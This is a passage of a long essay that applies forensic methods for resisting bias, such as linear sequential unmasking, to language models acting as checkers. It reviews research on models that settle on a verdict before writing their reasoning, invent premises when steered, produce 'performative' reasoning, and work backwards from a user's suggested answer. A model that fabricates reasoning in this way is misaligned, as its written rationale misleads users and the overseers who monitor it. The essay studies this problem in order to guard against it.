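Researchers also disagree about how much a visible comparison print affects the first marking. Schiffer and Champod found no effect, but Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Dror, Champod and others as evidence that seeing the comparison print can bias the analysis. If the effect is small, recording the marking before seeing that print will do little to improve the marking and will mainly help expose later changes. None of the studies that Quigley-McBride and colleagues list tests limits on revision.

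The case for a blind second examination rests on experiments such as the one by Langenburg and colleagues, in which an earlier opinion influenced fingerprint specialists. Dror reports that in April 2024 an Oregon judge barred prosecutors from telling jurors that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner had known those conclusions beforehand.

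An evidence line-up can accompany LSU. The examiner receives the suspect's sample among several from people known to be innocent, and must decide which one, if any, matches the crime-scene sample. An examiner who is guessing may pick an innocent person's sample, which reveals the error. Experiments have found that line-ups reduce bias, but Quigley-McBride and colleagues attribute this to examiners becoming more conservative rather than better at telling prints apart. A more conservative examiner makes fewer false identifications but also misses more true ones.

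### Use in laboratories

Laboratories have started using sequential unmasking without waiting for a trial of the full procedure. *Science serving justice* (Olckers and Hammatt, 2021) describes it as a common tool in DNA work, and ISHI's *Implementation of Information Management Tools in DNA Casework Workshop* teaches analysts to rate information with an LSU-E worksheet. Quigley-McBride and colleagues say that a growing number of laboratories use LSU but that few have published how they do it. The published accounts they cite come from forensic entomology, firearms examination and bloodstain analysis.

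These accounts can help another laboratory set up the procedure, but they do not measure its effect on errors. The worksheet also came out without such a measurement. In a news item from CSAFE, the US forensic statistics centre that funded the work, Quigley-McBride invited laboratories to join initial testing of the worksheet and report how well it worked in practice.

### Does context make examiners more accurate?

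Some critics think withholding context may be a mistake. Curley and colleagues argued that even irrelevant context may help examiners reach accurate decisions. Suppose an examiner cannot quite decide whether two prints match and then learns that the suspect has confessed. Most people who confess are presumably guilty, so the examiner will probably be right more often by leaning towards an identification.

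Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, accepts that this can happen but argues that it can still damage the evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the same finger made both prints, A the hypothesis that different fingers made them, and E what the examiner observes in the prints. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio,

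LR = p(E | H) / p(E | A),

which compares how probable the observations are under each hypothesis. Background information is relevant to the examiner's task if it changes either of these probabilities. A curved surface does, because it can make two prints from one finger look different. A confession does not, because prints from the same finger look just as similar whether or not the suspect has confessed. The confession makes H more likely, but the jury will hear about it separately. If it has also influenced the examiner, the jury will count it twice.

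Thompson then modelled what happens when context makes an examiner more willing to report an identification. In the model, each pair of prints has a perceived similarity. For pairs from different fingers, similarity follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For pairs from the same finger, the mean is 3.52 and the standard deviation is 1.54. Thompson fitted these values to a large test of fingerprint examiners' accuracy. An examiner reports an identification when the similarity is above 2.97, an exclusion when it is below 1.21, and an inconclusive result in between.

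The value of a reported identification is the rate of true identifications divided by the rate of false ones. Thompson puts this ratio at about 500 at a threshold of 2.97, about 250 at 2.75, and 38.7 at 2. (The published means and standard deviations imply slightly lower figures of about 430, 230 and 37.) The ratio falls because false identifications are very rare at the highest threshold, and lowering it raises their rate by a much larger factor than the rate of true ones. The jury hears "identification" in every case and cannot know which threshold the examiner used.

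Thompson also built a simple model of a court in which an eyewitness picks out 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if both the eyewitness and the examiner identify the suspect. If the eyewitness identifies the suspect but the fingerprint result is inconclusive, it convicts 50% of the time. In all other cases it acquits. When the identification threshold falls from 3.00 to 2.00 and the exclusion threshold falls from 1.25 to 0.25, the share of guilty suspects convicted rises from 62.4% to 74.4%, and the share of innocent suspects convicted rises from 1.61% to 6.30%.

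These conviction rates are less persuasive than the likelihood ratios. In the model, about 97% of false convictions follow an inconclusive result at the higher thresholds, and about 89% do at the lower ones. The increase therefore depends heavily on the assumptions that courts convict half the time on an eyewitness and an inconclusive fingerprint, and that both thresholds fall together. The loss of value in an identification depends on neither assumption.

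Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023), in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, present Thompson's analysis as a correction to "errant forensic logic", but it is less decisive against the critics than this suggests. Thompson scored each correct outcome +1, each false acquittal −1 and each false conviction −10. The strictest thresholds produced the best total when only 10% of suspects were guilty, but the most lenient did when 90% were guilty, scoring 49 compared with 15 for the strictest. An examiner who could tell strong cases from weak ones might therefore improve the overall results by adjusting the threshold to each case.

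Thompson doubts that examiners could do this well, because most of what they know about a case comes from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted. He also argues that weighing the whole case is not their job, and that a lower threshold puts innocent suspects at more risk in order to convict others. An examiner who does adjust the threshold should at least disclose it. These replies seem stronger to me than the numbers from the model court, which he meant only as an illustration.

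The analysis supports withholding irrelevant information, but it gives little support to the other parts of LSU. An examiner can record every feature honestly before seeing the suspect's print, learn about a confession, and then accept a lower degree of similarity as sufficient. The record would show no suspicious changes. Some European examiners report a likelihood ratio instead of a verdict, which removes the threshold, but Thompson notes that context might still influence the ratio.

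### Relevance, cost and second looks

Thompson's definition of relevance is clear in principle, but applying it takes knowledge of the field. Photographs of the crime scene are very relevant to a bloodstain analyst but of little use to a fingerprint examiner. Sometimes the biasing information is part of the evidence, as when a handwriting examiner has to read a threatening letter to study the writing. A case manager can also withhold something the examiner turns out to need. With a list of what the manager withheld and why, the laboratory could release the information later and record any effect on the conclusion.

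A more practical objection is that a small laboratory may not have enough staff for the procedure. In the burglary case, the laboratory needed a case manager, a second analyst for the database search and a verifier who knew nothing about the first result. Quigley-McBride and colleagues recommend a single shared worksheet for each case to avoid duplicated work, but someone still has to screen the information. However, an examiner working alone can follow part of the procedure by marking the crime-scene print before opening the suspect's file.

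The last objection is that strict limits on revision could prevent useful corrections. Seeing the suspect's print may help the examiner notice a real feature they overlooked or a plain mistake in their first marking. Dror and colleagues allowed revision for this reason. For marks that the examiner first made with high confidence, blind review is slower than a ban on changes, but it still allows mistakes to be corrected.

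## What the forensic remedy would mean for a language model

A fingerprint examiner who follows linear sequential unmasking marks the features of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. Telling an AI checker to write its reasons before its verdict usually doesn't give the same protection, because the model has already read the biasing cue when it starts writing.

### Writing, settling and exposure

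Writing order is the order in which the rationale and verdict appear in the text. Settling order is whether the model's preference for a verdict becomes stable before or after it works through the evidence. Exposure order is the order in which the model receives the material, the claim, and any cues. Linear sequential unmasking (LSU) controls exposure order, while an instruction to give reasons first controls only writing order. Neither sets the settling order directly, but a cue cannot influence which verdict the model settles on until the model has received it.

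Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured the gap between when a model settles on an answer and when it writes that answer. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, whether the sum of four numbers was even, and had it write five lines ending in a yes-or-no verdict. At each token (a word or part of a word), they calculated how likely the model was to give each answer. They counted the model as settled once its eventual answer had at least 88% of the probability and remained the more likely one until the verdict appeared.

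On average, the verdict appeared at token 43 and the model had settled 17 tokens earlier, after writing more than half of the text. When the question was whether one sum was larger than another, the verdict came at around token 37 and the model had settled about 31 tokens earlier, almost at the start. The writing order was the same in both tasks, but the written working had a real chance to affect the answer only in the first. These were simple tasks, and the measure depends on the exact answer words the researchers scored, so the token counts may not apply to a long proof review.

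The order of exposure offers a firmer guarantee for a language model than for a human examiner. Language models often use a causal mask, which, as MIT News explains, lets each word draw only on the words before it. Notes that such a model writes before a cue arrives therefore cannot depend on the cue. If the model reads a newspaper article before the claim, the claim cannot affect how it represents the article, but if the claim comes first, it can affect how the model represents every sentence. A program can also log every word that a model received, whereas a human examiner may pick up a hint from a colleague's tone of voice.

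### Why writing the reasons first may not help

Let x be everything the model receives, r the rationale and v the verdict. The probability of a particular rationale and verdict together is

p(r, v | x) = p(v | x) p(r | x, v) = p(r | x) p(v | x, r).

The middle expression describes a model that picks a verdict and then writes a rationale to suit it, while the last describes a model that writes a rationale and then draws a verdict from it. Because the two expressions are equal, both models could produce the same outputs equally often, and nobody could tell them apart by reading those outputs without an intervention, such as changing the cue.

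Suppose a model has an internal leaning towards "refuted" or away from it, and a cue raises the chance of a "refuted" leaning from 0.5 to 0.8. The model writes its rationale first. The rationale argues for "refuted" with probability 0.95 if the model leans that way and 0.10 if it does not, and the verdict always follows the rationale. If q is the chance of a "refuted" leaning, then

p(refuted) = 0.95q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.10 + 0.85q.

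The figure is 52.5% without the cue and 78% with it, a rise of 25.5 points. If the model simply announced its leaning, the cue would raise the figure by 30 points, from 50% to 80%, so writing the reasons first leaves 85% of the cue's effect in place. Withholding the cue removes its influence but does not make the verdict right.

Deleting or replacing the rationale would not reveal the problem. In this example the verdict always follows the rationale, so a researcher who swapped in a rationale for the opposite side would see the verdict change and might conclude that the rationale determined the verdict. That would be correct, but with the cue present, 97% of the "refuted" verdicts came from runs in which the model already leaned toward "refuted".

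The numbers are invented, and writing the reasons first would look better with different ones. If the rationale supported "refuted" with probability 0.60 under one leaning and 0.45 under the other, the cue would raise the share of "refuted" verdicts only from 52.5% to 57%. The benefit of writing the reasons first therefore depends on how far the evidence, rather than the leaning, determines what the model writes, which has to be measured for each model and task.

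### A fact-check in the forensic order

Take again the claim that a bridge opened in 1932, the article that dates the first cars to June 1934, and the note in which the editor calls the claim wrong. Suppose an earlier checker has also given a verdict. A pipeline, meaning a program that passes material to one or more models in fixed steps, could follow LSU like this:

| Forensic measure | Equivalent in the pipeline |
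|---|---|
| A case manager screens the file | A program holds back the editor's note and the earlier verdict |
| The examiner marks the crime-scene print alone | A model reads the article without the claim and lists what it reports about the bridge's history, with exact quotations |
| The examiner saves the record | The program stores the notes where the model cannot edit them |
| The examiner sees the suspect's print | A model receives the notes and the claim, and gives a verdict |
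| The examiner logs and justifies any change | The model may add to the notes, but the program keeps the original and the reason for each addition |
| A second examiner works blind | A fresh copy of the model repeats the check without the first copy's notes or verdict |

Thompson's test of relevance can guide the screening. In a code review, the fact that a program will run on old hardware is relevant because it affects which behaviour counts as a fault. The author's seniority is irrelevant, even if senior engineers make fewer mistakes, because the same code does the same thing whoever wrote it.

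Withholding can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a coding mistake. *HALLMARK* (2026) describes a set of test cases for models that check citations. Its developers hid each entry's web address so that a model could not look it up instead of checking the citation. However, they removed the address only when passing an entry to a model, so it remained in the stored files. One script read those files directly and put some addresses into the prompt. In the worst-affected of the main results, this exposed 7 of 1,119 entries, too few to change the false-alarm rate by one percentage point. The developers now remove the address when they construct the entry, which protects every later step.

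The stored notes correspond to the locked notes that Tapwal and colleagues' judge used to score summaries on four criteria, including accuracy and completeness. Locking the notes prevents later changes, but a label that the judge saw before writing them can still influence them, so locking works best when the judge sees the label only after the notes are locked.

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes locking the judge's scores in a way that outsiders can check. A hash function turns the scores into a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The system publishes this code before it discloses which model wrote each answer. Anyone can later confirm that the scores stayed the same, but the judge may already have recognised a model by its style.

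If the verdict must rest only on notes the model took before seeing the claim, the model may miss the one sentence in a long article that matters, just as fingerprint examiners often noticed real minutiae only after seeing the comparison print. The rule could instead let the model add notes later, provided that each addition is logged with a quotation the program can find in the article. The log would still show how much of the evidence the model added after seeing the claim.

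Another checker's verdict is easier to withhold, because the model never needs it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), Kapetanovic and colleagues ran 192,000 evaluations and found that including an earlier score in the data given to a judge pulled its rating towards that score. A program can compare two checkers' verdicts without showing either checker the other's.

Seeing the earlier verdict may make the second checker more accurate while making the pipeline worse. Thompson calls this the criminalist's paradox when it happens in forensic work. Suppose one checker is right 90% of the time and another 80%, they choose between two verdicts, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right 97% of the time. If the second checker instead repeats the first one's verdict, its own accuracy rises to 90%, but the verdict they agree on is right only 90% of the time.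 Anyone who still treats their agreement as two independent opinions will trust it too much.

*OpenSkill* (2026), which describes agents that write and refine their own skills, includes a blind second checker, the verifier. This is a fresh language model session that can open the first model's output files but not its conversation, reasoning or code. The verifier works out the expected results itself or takes them from outside reference material, and an ordinary program counts how many tests the output passes. In later rounds, the verifier still cannot see the first model's reasoning, but it inherits its own earlier tests and list of failures, so it is not blind to its previous conclusions.

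### People who work with AI

No published work appears to apply LSU by name to a language model acting as the checker. Existing work explicitly applies it to people who use AI or judge its output. *GenAI Mirage* (2023) recommends LSU-E to analysts deciding whether an image or recording is a deepfake.

Stewart and Kukucka recommend LSU-E for investigators who use face-recognition software. The software would hide its confidence scores until the investigator had recorded a decision. The investigator could then change the decision, but the change would also be recorded, and a colleague would repeat the comparison blind. Stewart and Kukucka also suggest that the candidate list include people known to be innocent, such as someone who died before the crime. Their experiment tested the bias but did not test these remedies.

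At least one fingerprint-search system applies part of the forensic remedy. According to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, examiners see the comparison print only after they have analysed the crime-scene mark, but the candidate list still includes the software's score. The police were considering whether to remove the score and shuffle the list, but wanted more research first.

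There is little evidence on whether people resist AI better if they judge first, and it is mixed. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* recounts an experiment by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, saw a program's prediction and then answered again. They adjusted their predictions in only a minority of cases, but they may have ignored the program because they learned it was right just 68% of the time, not because they had answered first. In a pilot study of crime-scene images, *AI as a decision support tool in forensic image analysis*, experts analysed every image before reading what AI tools had written about it. The findings indicated that the AI's account might still influence later evaluations.

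### What copying makes possible

Resetting a model is much easier than finding an examiner who has not heard about the case. A pipeline can use separate sessions of the same model where a small laboratory would run short of staff, though this takes more computing.

Copying also allows an experiment that is impossible with one person, who cannot judge the same case for the first time twice. One copy can receive the material m with a cue c and another can receive m alone. Tapwal and colleagues call a judge cue-invariant if

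p(v | m, c) = p(v | m),

and if the measurable features of its rationale, such as wording that favours one label, also stay the same on average. They compare judgments made without labels to judgments made with true labels, false labels or an impressive but meaningless badge. In a further condition, the judge sees false labels first and the true ones afterwards. This reverses the forensic order, so it tests whether a judge recovers from a bad start, not whether a clean start protects it. Cue invariance is also no proof of competence, since a checker that always answers "refuted" would pass.

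Copies of one model are also poor substitutes for independent examiners because they share whatever they learned in training, so they may all misunderstand the same theorem. The 97% figure in the example of the two checkers depended on their errors being independent, and two copies of one model would probably do worse. Using a different model as the second checker may help if its training did not produce the same mistakes.

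### Training and the claim itself

Hefetz (2025), in *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, argues that people need blind review and control of information because their bias comes from experience and context, while AI needs transparency and independent validation because its bias comes from training data and design. This division suits Hefetz's examples, which include face recognition and a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, but it suits language models less well. Besides carrying biases from training, they can pick up contextual bias from the case files, notes and earlier verdicts they read.

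LSU cannot remove a leaning that the model acquired in training. If training had left the model in the worked example with a 0.8 chance of leaning towards "refuted", withholding the editor's note would not lower that chance. The model may also have seen the test material in training. *HALLMARK* includes unique strings of text that a model could repeat only if it had memorised the data, and no model in the tests repeated one. This suggests that the models had not memorised the data word for word, but a model could still remember that a particular citation is false without being able to recite the file.

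The claim under test poses a different problem, because it is a hypothesis and the checker has to see it eventually. A neutral question can delay that. Dror advises asking a witness who watches security footage whether they recognise anyone, rather than whether they recognise a named suspect. Similarly, a pipeline can prompt a model with "When did the bridge open?" before "Did the bridge open in 1932?" The first prompt gives the model the subject to look for but not the proposed answer.

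Locked notes can show that a model later changed its interpretation of the evidence, but they cannot include sources it never looked for. This limit matters most when the checker has to find its own evidence. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) separates confirmation bias in how a model interprets evidence from bias in which evidence it selects.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that selection is often the weaker point. The order of search results shifted the study's measure of anchoring by 9.6 to 45.5 percentage points across eight models. When the models received all the evidence at once, the shift was at most one point in seven of them and 7.5 in the eighth. A planted hypothesis shifted the measure of confirmation bias by 34 to 43.5 points in GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3-Next, but by no more than two in Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The harm from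 showing a checker the claim early may therefore range from almost none to serious, depending on the model.

The forensic procedure works less well for proofs than for newspaper articles. An article about a bridge exists independently of the claim someone checks against it, but a proof is an argument for its theorem, so a checker cannot examine the steps without learning what they are meant to establish. Before reading the proof, the checker could try to prove the theorem or list what any proof would have to show. This may fail for a hard theorem, and for an easier one it may create a new bias if the checker then mistakes an unfamiliar approach for an error.

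## Evidence from inside models that the answer comes before the reasoning

A checker's written output does not show when it reached its verdict, but researchers who run a model on their own computers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. If the activations indicate the final answer before the model has written any reasoning, the answer may have come first.

### Reading an answer with a probe

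For every token, a model computes a long list of numbers, and each of its layers updates the list. A linear probe tests whether such a list contains a particular piece of information. To build one for yes/no questions, researchers average the lists from runs that ended in "yes", average those from runs that ended in "no", and subtract the "no" average from the "yes" average. The result is a direction, w. They score a new run by the cosine similarity between its list and w, which is close to 1 if the two point the same way and negative if the list points away from w.

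Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the lists averaged (3, 1) before a "yes" and (1, 2) before a "no". The direction w is then (2, −1). A new run with the list (4, 1) scores 0.76 and one with (1, 3) scores −0.14, so the probe ranks the first run as more likely to end in "yes".

In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a later version of *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso built probes of this kind for five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to decide whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a statement about sport was plausible, whether an action was socially acceptable and whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The probes read the activations at the colon after "Let's think step by step", just before the reasoning began. The researchers shuffled which answer was option A and which was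 B, so a preference for one letter could not explain a probe's success.

They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" run above a randomly chosen "no" run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The accuracy figures below are averages across the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC, lowest to highest | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
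|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

The probes did best on the two tasks where written reasoning made almost no difference and worst on logical deduction, where it helped most. Cox and colleagues conclude that models often work out the answers to logical deduction problems while writing. Across models within that task, however, the pattern reverses. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6%, the largest gain, and its probe was the best of the five. Reasoning did not improve the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B, whose probe was the worst. A low AUC may therefore sometimes mean that a weak model has no stable answer for the probe to detect.

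The probes followed the models' answers, including the wrong ones. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got about a third of the anachronism questions wrong after reasoning, yet its probe reached 0.988, which would be impossible if the probe detected only the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found the same when measuring how early a model settled on whether one sum was larger than another. In eight runs the model settled on a wrong answer, on average about 19 tokens before writing it.

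Even when a probe can read a model's answer before the written reasoning begins, the model may have based that answer on evidence in the question. One of the anachronism questions has a man talking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. By the time the probe takes its reading, the model has processed the word "iPhone" and may have recognised the anachronism while reading, which would be quick but not conclusion-first reasoning.

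Models can still change an answer that probes detect before the reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning on anachronism questions with an ellipsis, the models changed 2% to 14% of their answers. When they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, the models changed 52% to 78%, although the probes for this task were nearly perfect. On social acceptability questions, misleading reasoning changed only 10% to 38% of answers.

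### Pushing a model towards the wrong answer

A probe may pick up something that accompanies the answer without influencing it. To find out, Cox and colleagues used activation steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction w to the activations while the model writes:

x′ = x + αw,

where x is the original list of numbers and α sets the strength of the push. In the two-number example, a push with α = 2 turns (1, 3) into (5, 1), and the similarity to w rises from −0.14 to 0.79. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the opposite answer.

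Pushing along w changed the models' answers in more than half of cases. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model reduced to guessing would also get half of the yes/no questions wrong. As a control, the researchers pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. The share of answers changed by these random pushes generally levelled off at about half, and pushes along w changed more answers for every model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, where most answers stayed the same under the random pushes.

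The researchers then looked at how the models justified their new answers, sorting the reasoning by whether its premises were true and whether its conclusion followed from them. Take the sentence "Lionel Messi shot a free throw". Messi is a footballer and free throws belong to basketball, so the sentence is implausible. After a push towards "plausible", the reasoning could take these forms:

| Premises | Conclusion follows? | Name | Example |
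|---|---|---|---|
| All true | Yes | Sound reasoning | None, since true premises do not support the wrong answer |
| All true | No | Non-entailment | Messi is a footballer. Free throws are part of basketball. So the sentence is plausible. |
| At least one false | Yes | Confabulation | Messi is a basketball player. Free throws are part of basketball. So the sentence is plausible. |
| At least one false | No | Hallucination | Messi is a tennis player. Free throws are part of basketball. So the sentence is plausible. |

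A steered model did produce the false statement that Messi is a basketball player, but the other examples are invented to match. Confabulation is the form most like a checker inventing a flaw to justify a rejection, because in both cases a false premise supports the answer.

GPT-5-mini classified a sample of 200 pieces of reasoning that led to changed answers, labelling 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, 108 as hallucination and 5 as sound. More than three-quarters therefore contained a false premise, but in most of those the premise did not support the answer. Hallucination became more common as the steering grew stronger, so many of the false premises may have come from the incoherence that strong steering tends to cause.

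The labels are somewhat uncertain. When GPT-5-mini sorted the same 200 again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. It was also shown the correct answer and that the model had missed it. A forensic reformer would object to this, because a judge who knows that an answer is wrong may be more likely to find a false premise.

The mix of categories was quite different in an earlier write-up by Cox and colleagues, which tested only Gemma 2 9B. Of 69 steered answers to the sports questions, GPT-4 labelled 34 as non-entailment, 31 as confabulation and four as other categories. With a larger model and moderate steering, false premises usually fit the new answer. In one run, the model accepted that the basketball player De'Aaron Fox had scored a bicycle kick, a football move, on the grounds that bicycle kicks are common in basketball.

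Models also misused facts given in the question. In one question, Mel had finished above Ada in a golf tournament. A steered Qwen model repeated this correctly but then inferred from it that Ada had finished above Mel, and so accepted the statement that Ada came first.

### What the steering experiments leave open

The obvious reading is that steering installs an answer and the model then invents premises to support it. Cox and colleagues also considered that steering might change what the model represents about Messi, in which case its reasoning would follow faithfully from a corrupted fact. They thought this unlikely because making an implausible sentence plausible takes a coordinated change. The model has to move the player into the right sport or the action into the player's sport, and it did this with many different sports.

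Their later paper weakens that reply by suggesting that the probes pick up general concepts such as plausibility, rather than a representation of "my answer is A". Pushing a model towards plausibility could make it treat any player and any action as belonging together. It would then write matching premises without first settling on an answer. The experiments show that changing one internal direction can change both the answer and the stated facts, but they do not show that the answer changed first.

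The push also continued while the model wrote its final answer, which makes non-entailment especially hard to interpret. When a model gives true premises and then the wrong answer, the answer may have been fixed before the reasoning and unaffected by it, or the push may have changed only the last few words. Stopping the push just before the answer would help separate these explanations, but the researchers left that for later work. Confabulation is less affected by this problem because the false premises appear earlier in the text.

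Other steering results are mixed. According to *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, steering models from three families towards a chosen option made them confabulate reasoning for it, though post-hoc reasoning was less common on step-by-step mathematics. Zhang and colleagues used steering to shift a model's preference between "yes" and "no", but this did not reliably change the answer it then wrote.

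The method did poorly on GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested. Reasoning models have had extra training, usually by reinforcement learning, to deliberate at length before they answer. On this model, the probes exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering along w changed hardly more answers than the random pushes did. The researchers suggest that reasoning models may depend more on what they write, but it may also be that this form of steering does not work well on them.

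Steering can show that a model is capable of inventing premises that fit an imposed answer, which is important for claim (c), that early verdicts cause invention. It doesn't show how often a model does this without steering, and nobody adds numbers to a checker's activations in ordinary use. The proportions in these samples also depend on the model, the task and how strongly the researchers steered.

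### Long reasoning on easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly require recall, and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. At successive points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer by using the model's activations, by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer, and by asking another model, the monitor, which answer the text so far had reached, if any.

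Linear probes that read a single token performed near chance here. The researchers succeeded with attention probes, which combine activations from many tokens and learn which to weight most heavily.

On the easier questions, the probe could often read the answer from the activations at the start, long before the monitor could find one in the text. The researchers call such reasoning performative. They measured it by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy changed as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and only 0.012 on the harder ones, where the two rose together. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so about half the gap remained on the harder questions.

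In one history question, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning started. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. In a question about Python, by contrast, the model first leaned towards an answer that would have been right for an older version of the language. At step 38 its reasoning took the version number into account, and both its text and its internal leaning changed.

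The gap partly measures how late a model announces its answer. A person who has a strong first guess but works through the alternatives before stating it would produce the same gap without pretending to think. But the extra text seems to have contributed little to accuracy on the easier questions. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, they saved 68% of the tokens on those questions and kept 97% of the accuracy.

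Some of the text did reflect real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. These responses had less than half as many moments of reconsideration, realisation or backtracking per step as the rest. But those moments did not reliably coincide with shifts in the model's leaning, so a reader cannot assume that the model changed its mind at each "wait".

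### The sentence where the answer stabilises

For harder problems, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to find the sentence at which a model commits. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded the probability p of the answer it then preferred. The commitment boundary is the sentence i with the largest increase,

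Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

Any series of numbers has a largest increase, so the boundary is meaningful only if that increase is much larger than the others. In more than 3,000 pieces of reasoning by GPT-OSS 20B, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the next largest. This model usually crossed the boundary 43% to 68% of the way through its reasoning, while a Gemma 4 model usually crossed it 13% to 23% of the way through.

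The researchers also altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and had the model answer from there, it gave its original answer 61% of the time. When they instead changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it gave its original answer 95% of the time. With half of the numbers changed, the rates fell to 27% and 72%.

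They describe the reasoning after the boundary as epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. This is a little overstated, since corrupting half of the later numbers still changed more than a quarter of the answers. Corrupting the later text was also a milder test, because the model could still use the intact earlier reasoning.

This pattern is mostly not a fault. If a proof checker works through twelve steps, finds an error in the last one and then explains the error, it has committed to a verdict before it finishes writing, but only after checking the proof. However, models often wrote words of doubt and rechecking after the boundary, so a reader of a checker's rationale might count "let me verify this again" as a second check when the verdict was already settled. Scalena and colleagues caution that the later text may still have other uses, such as adjusting the model's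 confidence.

Scalena and colleagues' experiment cannot show how often a verdict precedes all reasoning, because they discarded questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning. This may also explain why they found that the timing of the verdict depended mainly on the model family, whereas Boppana and colleagues found large differences between easy and hard questions. Discarding the easy questions would hide much of that difference.

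Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, likewise found that the set of questions mattered more than the model. At each step, they checked whether the activations favoured the correct answer and whether the text had stated it. Across nine models and seven sets of questions, the two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps, not far above the 50% expected from two coin flips.

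Li and colleagues found that in 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the model kept writing after its leaning towards an answer had stabilised. They call these "confabulated steps", but the term does not refer to invented facts, and the figure is not comparable with the rate of confabulation under steering. Replacing the text of these steps barely changed the accuracy of the final answers.

### A wrong answer that survived the reasoning

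In all the experiments so far, a model that settled on an answer early could still be right. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) uses a question whose obvious answer is wrong. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The user has to drive, because the car must be at the car wash.

Jo asked Qwen3-8B the question 210 times with varying instructions. It recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and made no recommendation in the other 6. Longer reasoning hardly helped. It had seemed to reduce the error in an initial run, but Jo found that a length limit had cut off many responses before they reached an answer. With a higher limit, the model recommended walking in at least 85% of runs under every set of instructions. In one response, the model discussed walking speed, weather and effort, and briefly raised the possibility that the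 car was already parked near the car wash, but didn't pursue it.

A model that misread the task throughout as a question about short journeys would also recommend walking, so these answers alone do not reveal an early commitment. To look for an early leaning, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 usable readings from unrelated prompts.

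Five of the six runs in this sample that ended in "drive" also read as "walk" just beforehand. If the readings are right, the model first leaned toward the wrong answer, and longer reasoning occasionally corrected it.

The probing results are preliminary, as Jo says. They come from only a few runs, all on one question and one model, and the oracle was very sensitive to wording. In a test where the text it read already contained the recommendation, the oracle found the answer in 11 of 16 cases when asked whether the model would say walk or drive, but in only 2 of 16 when asked what answer the model would give. The unrelated prompts are also a lenient comparison, because they never mentioned walking or driving to a car wash.

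### Working towards an answer that someone suggested

A checker often knows what answer someone else expects. In 2025 Anthropic traced how this affected a calculation by its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and summarised the work in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. A user asked for a calculation that ended with multiplying a cosine by five and rounding down, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model could not easily compute the cosine. It wrote that the value was 0.8, which gives exactly 4 when multiplied by five.

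The researchers traced which internal components had contributed to the 0.8. Some of them represented the user's suggested answer, 4, and the upcoming multiplication by five, so the model had worked backwards from that answer to an intermediate value. This is the most direct internal evidence of a model fabricating support for a conclusion, and the researchers found it without steering the model. However, it comes from close analysis of single prompts and from a calculation that was too hard for the model. A model is probably less likely to work backwards from a suggested answer when it can do the calculation itself.

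In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for a similar effect in thousands of multiple-choice questions. They gave the questions to three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag that marked one option as correct. They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, resistant if it kept its original answer, and aligned if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. For the probes, they used only responses whose reasoning did not mention the hint.

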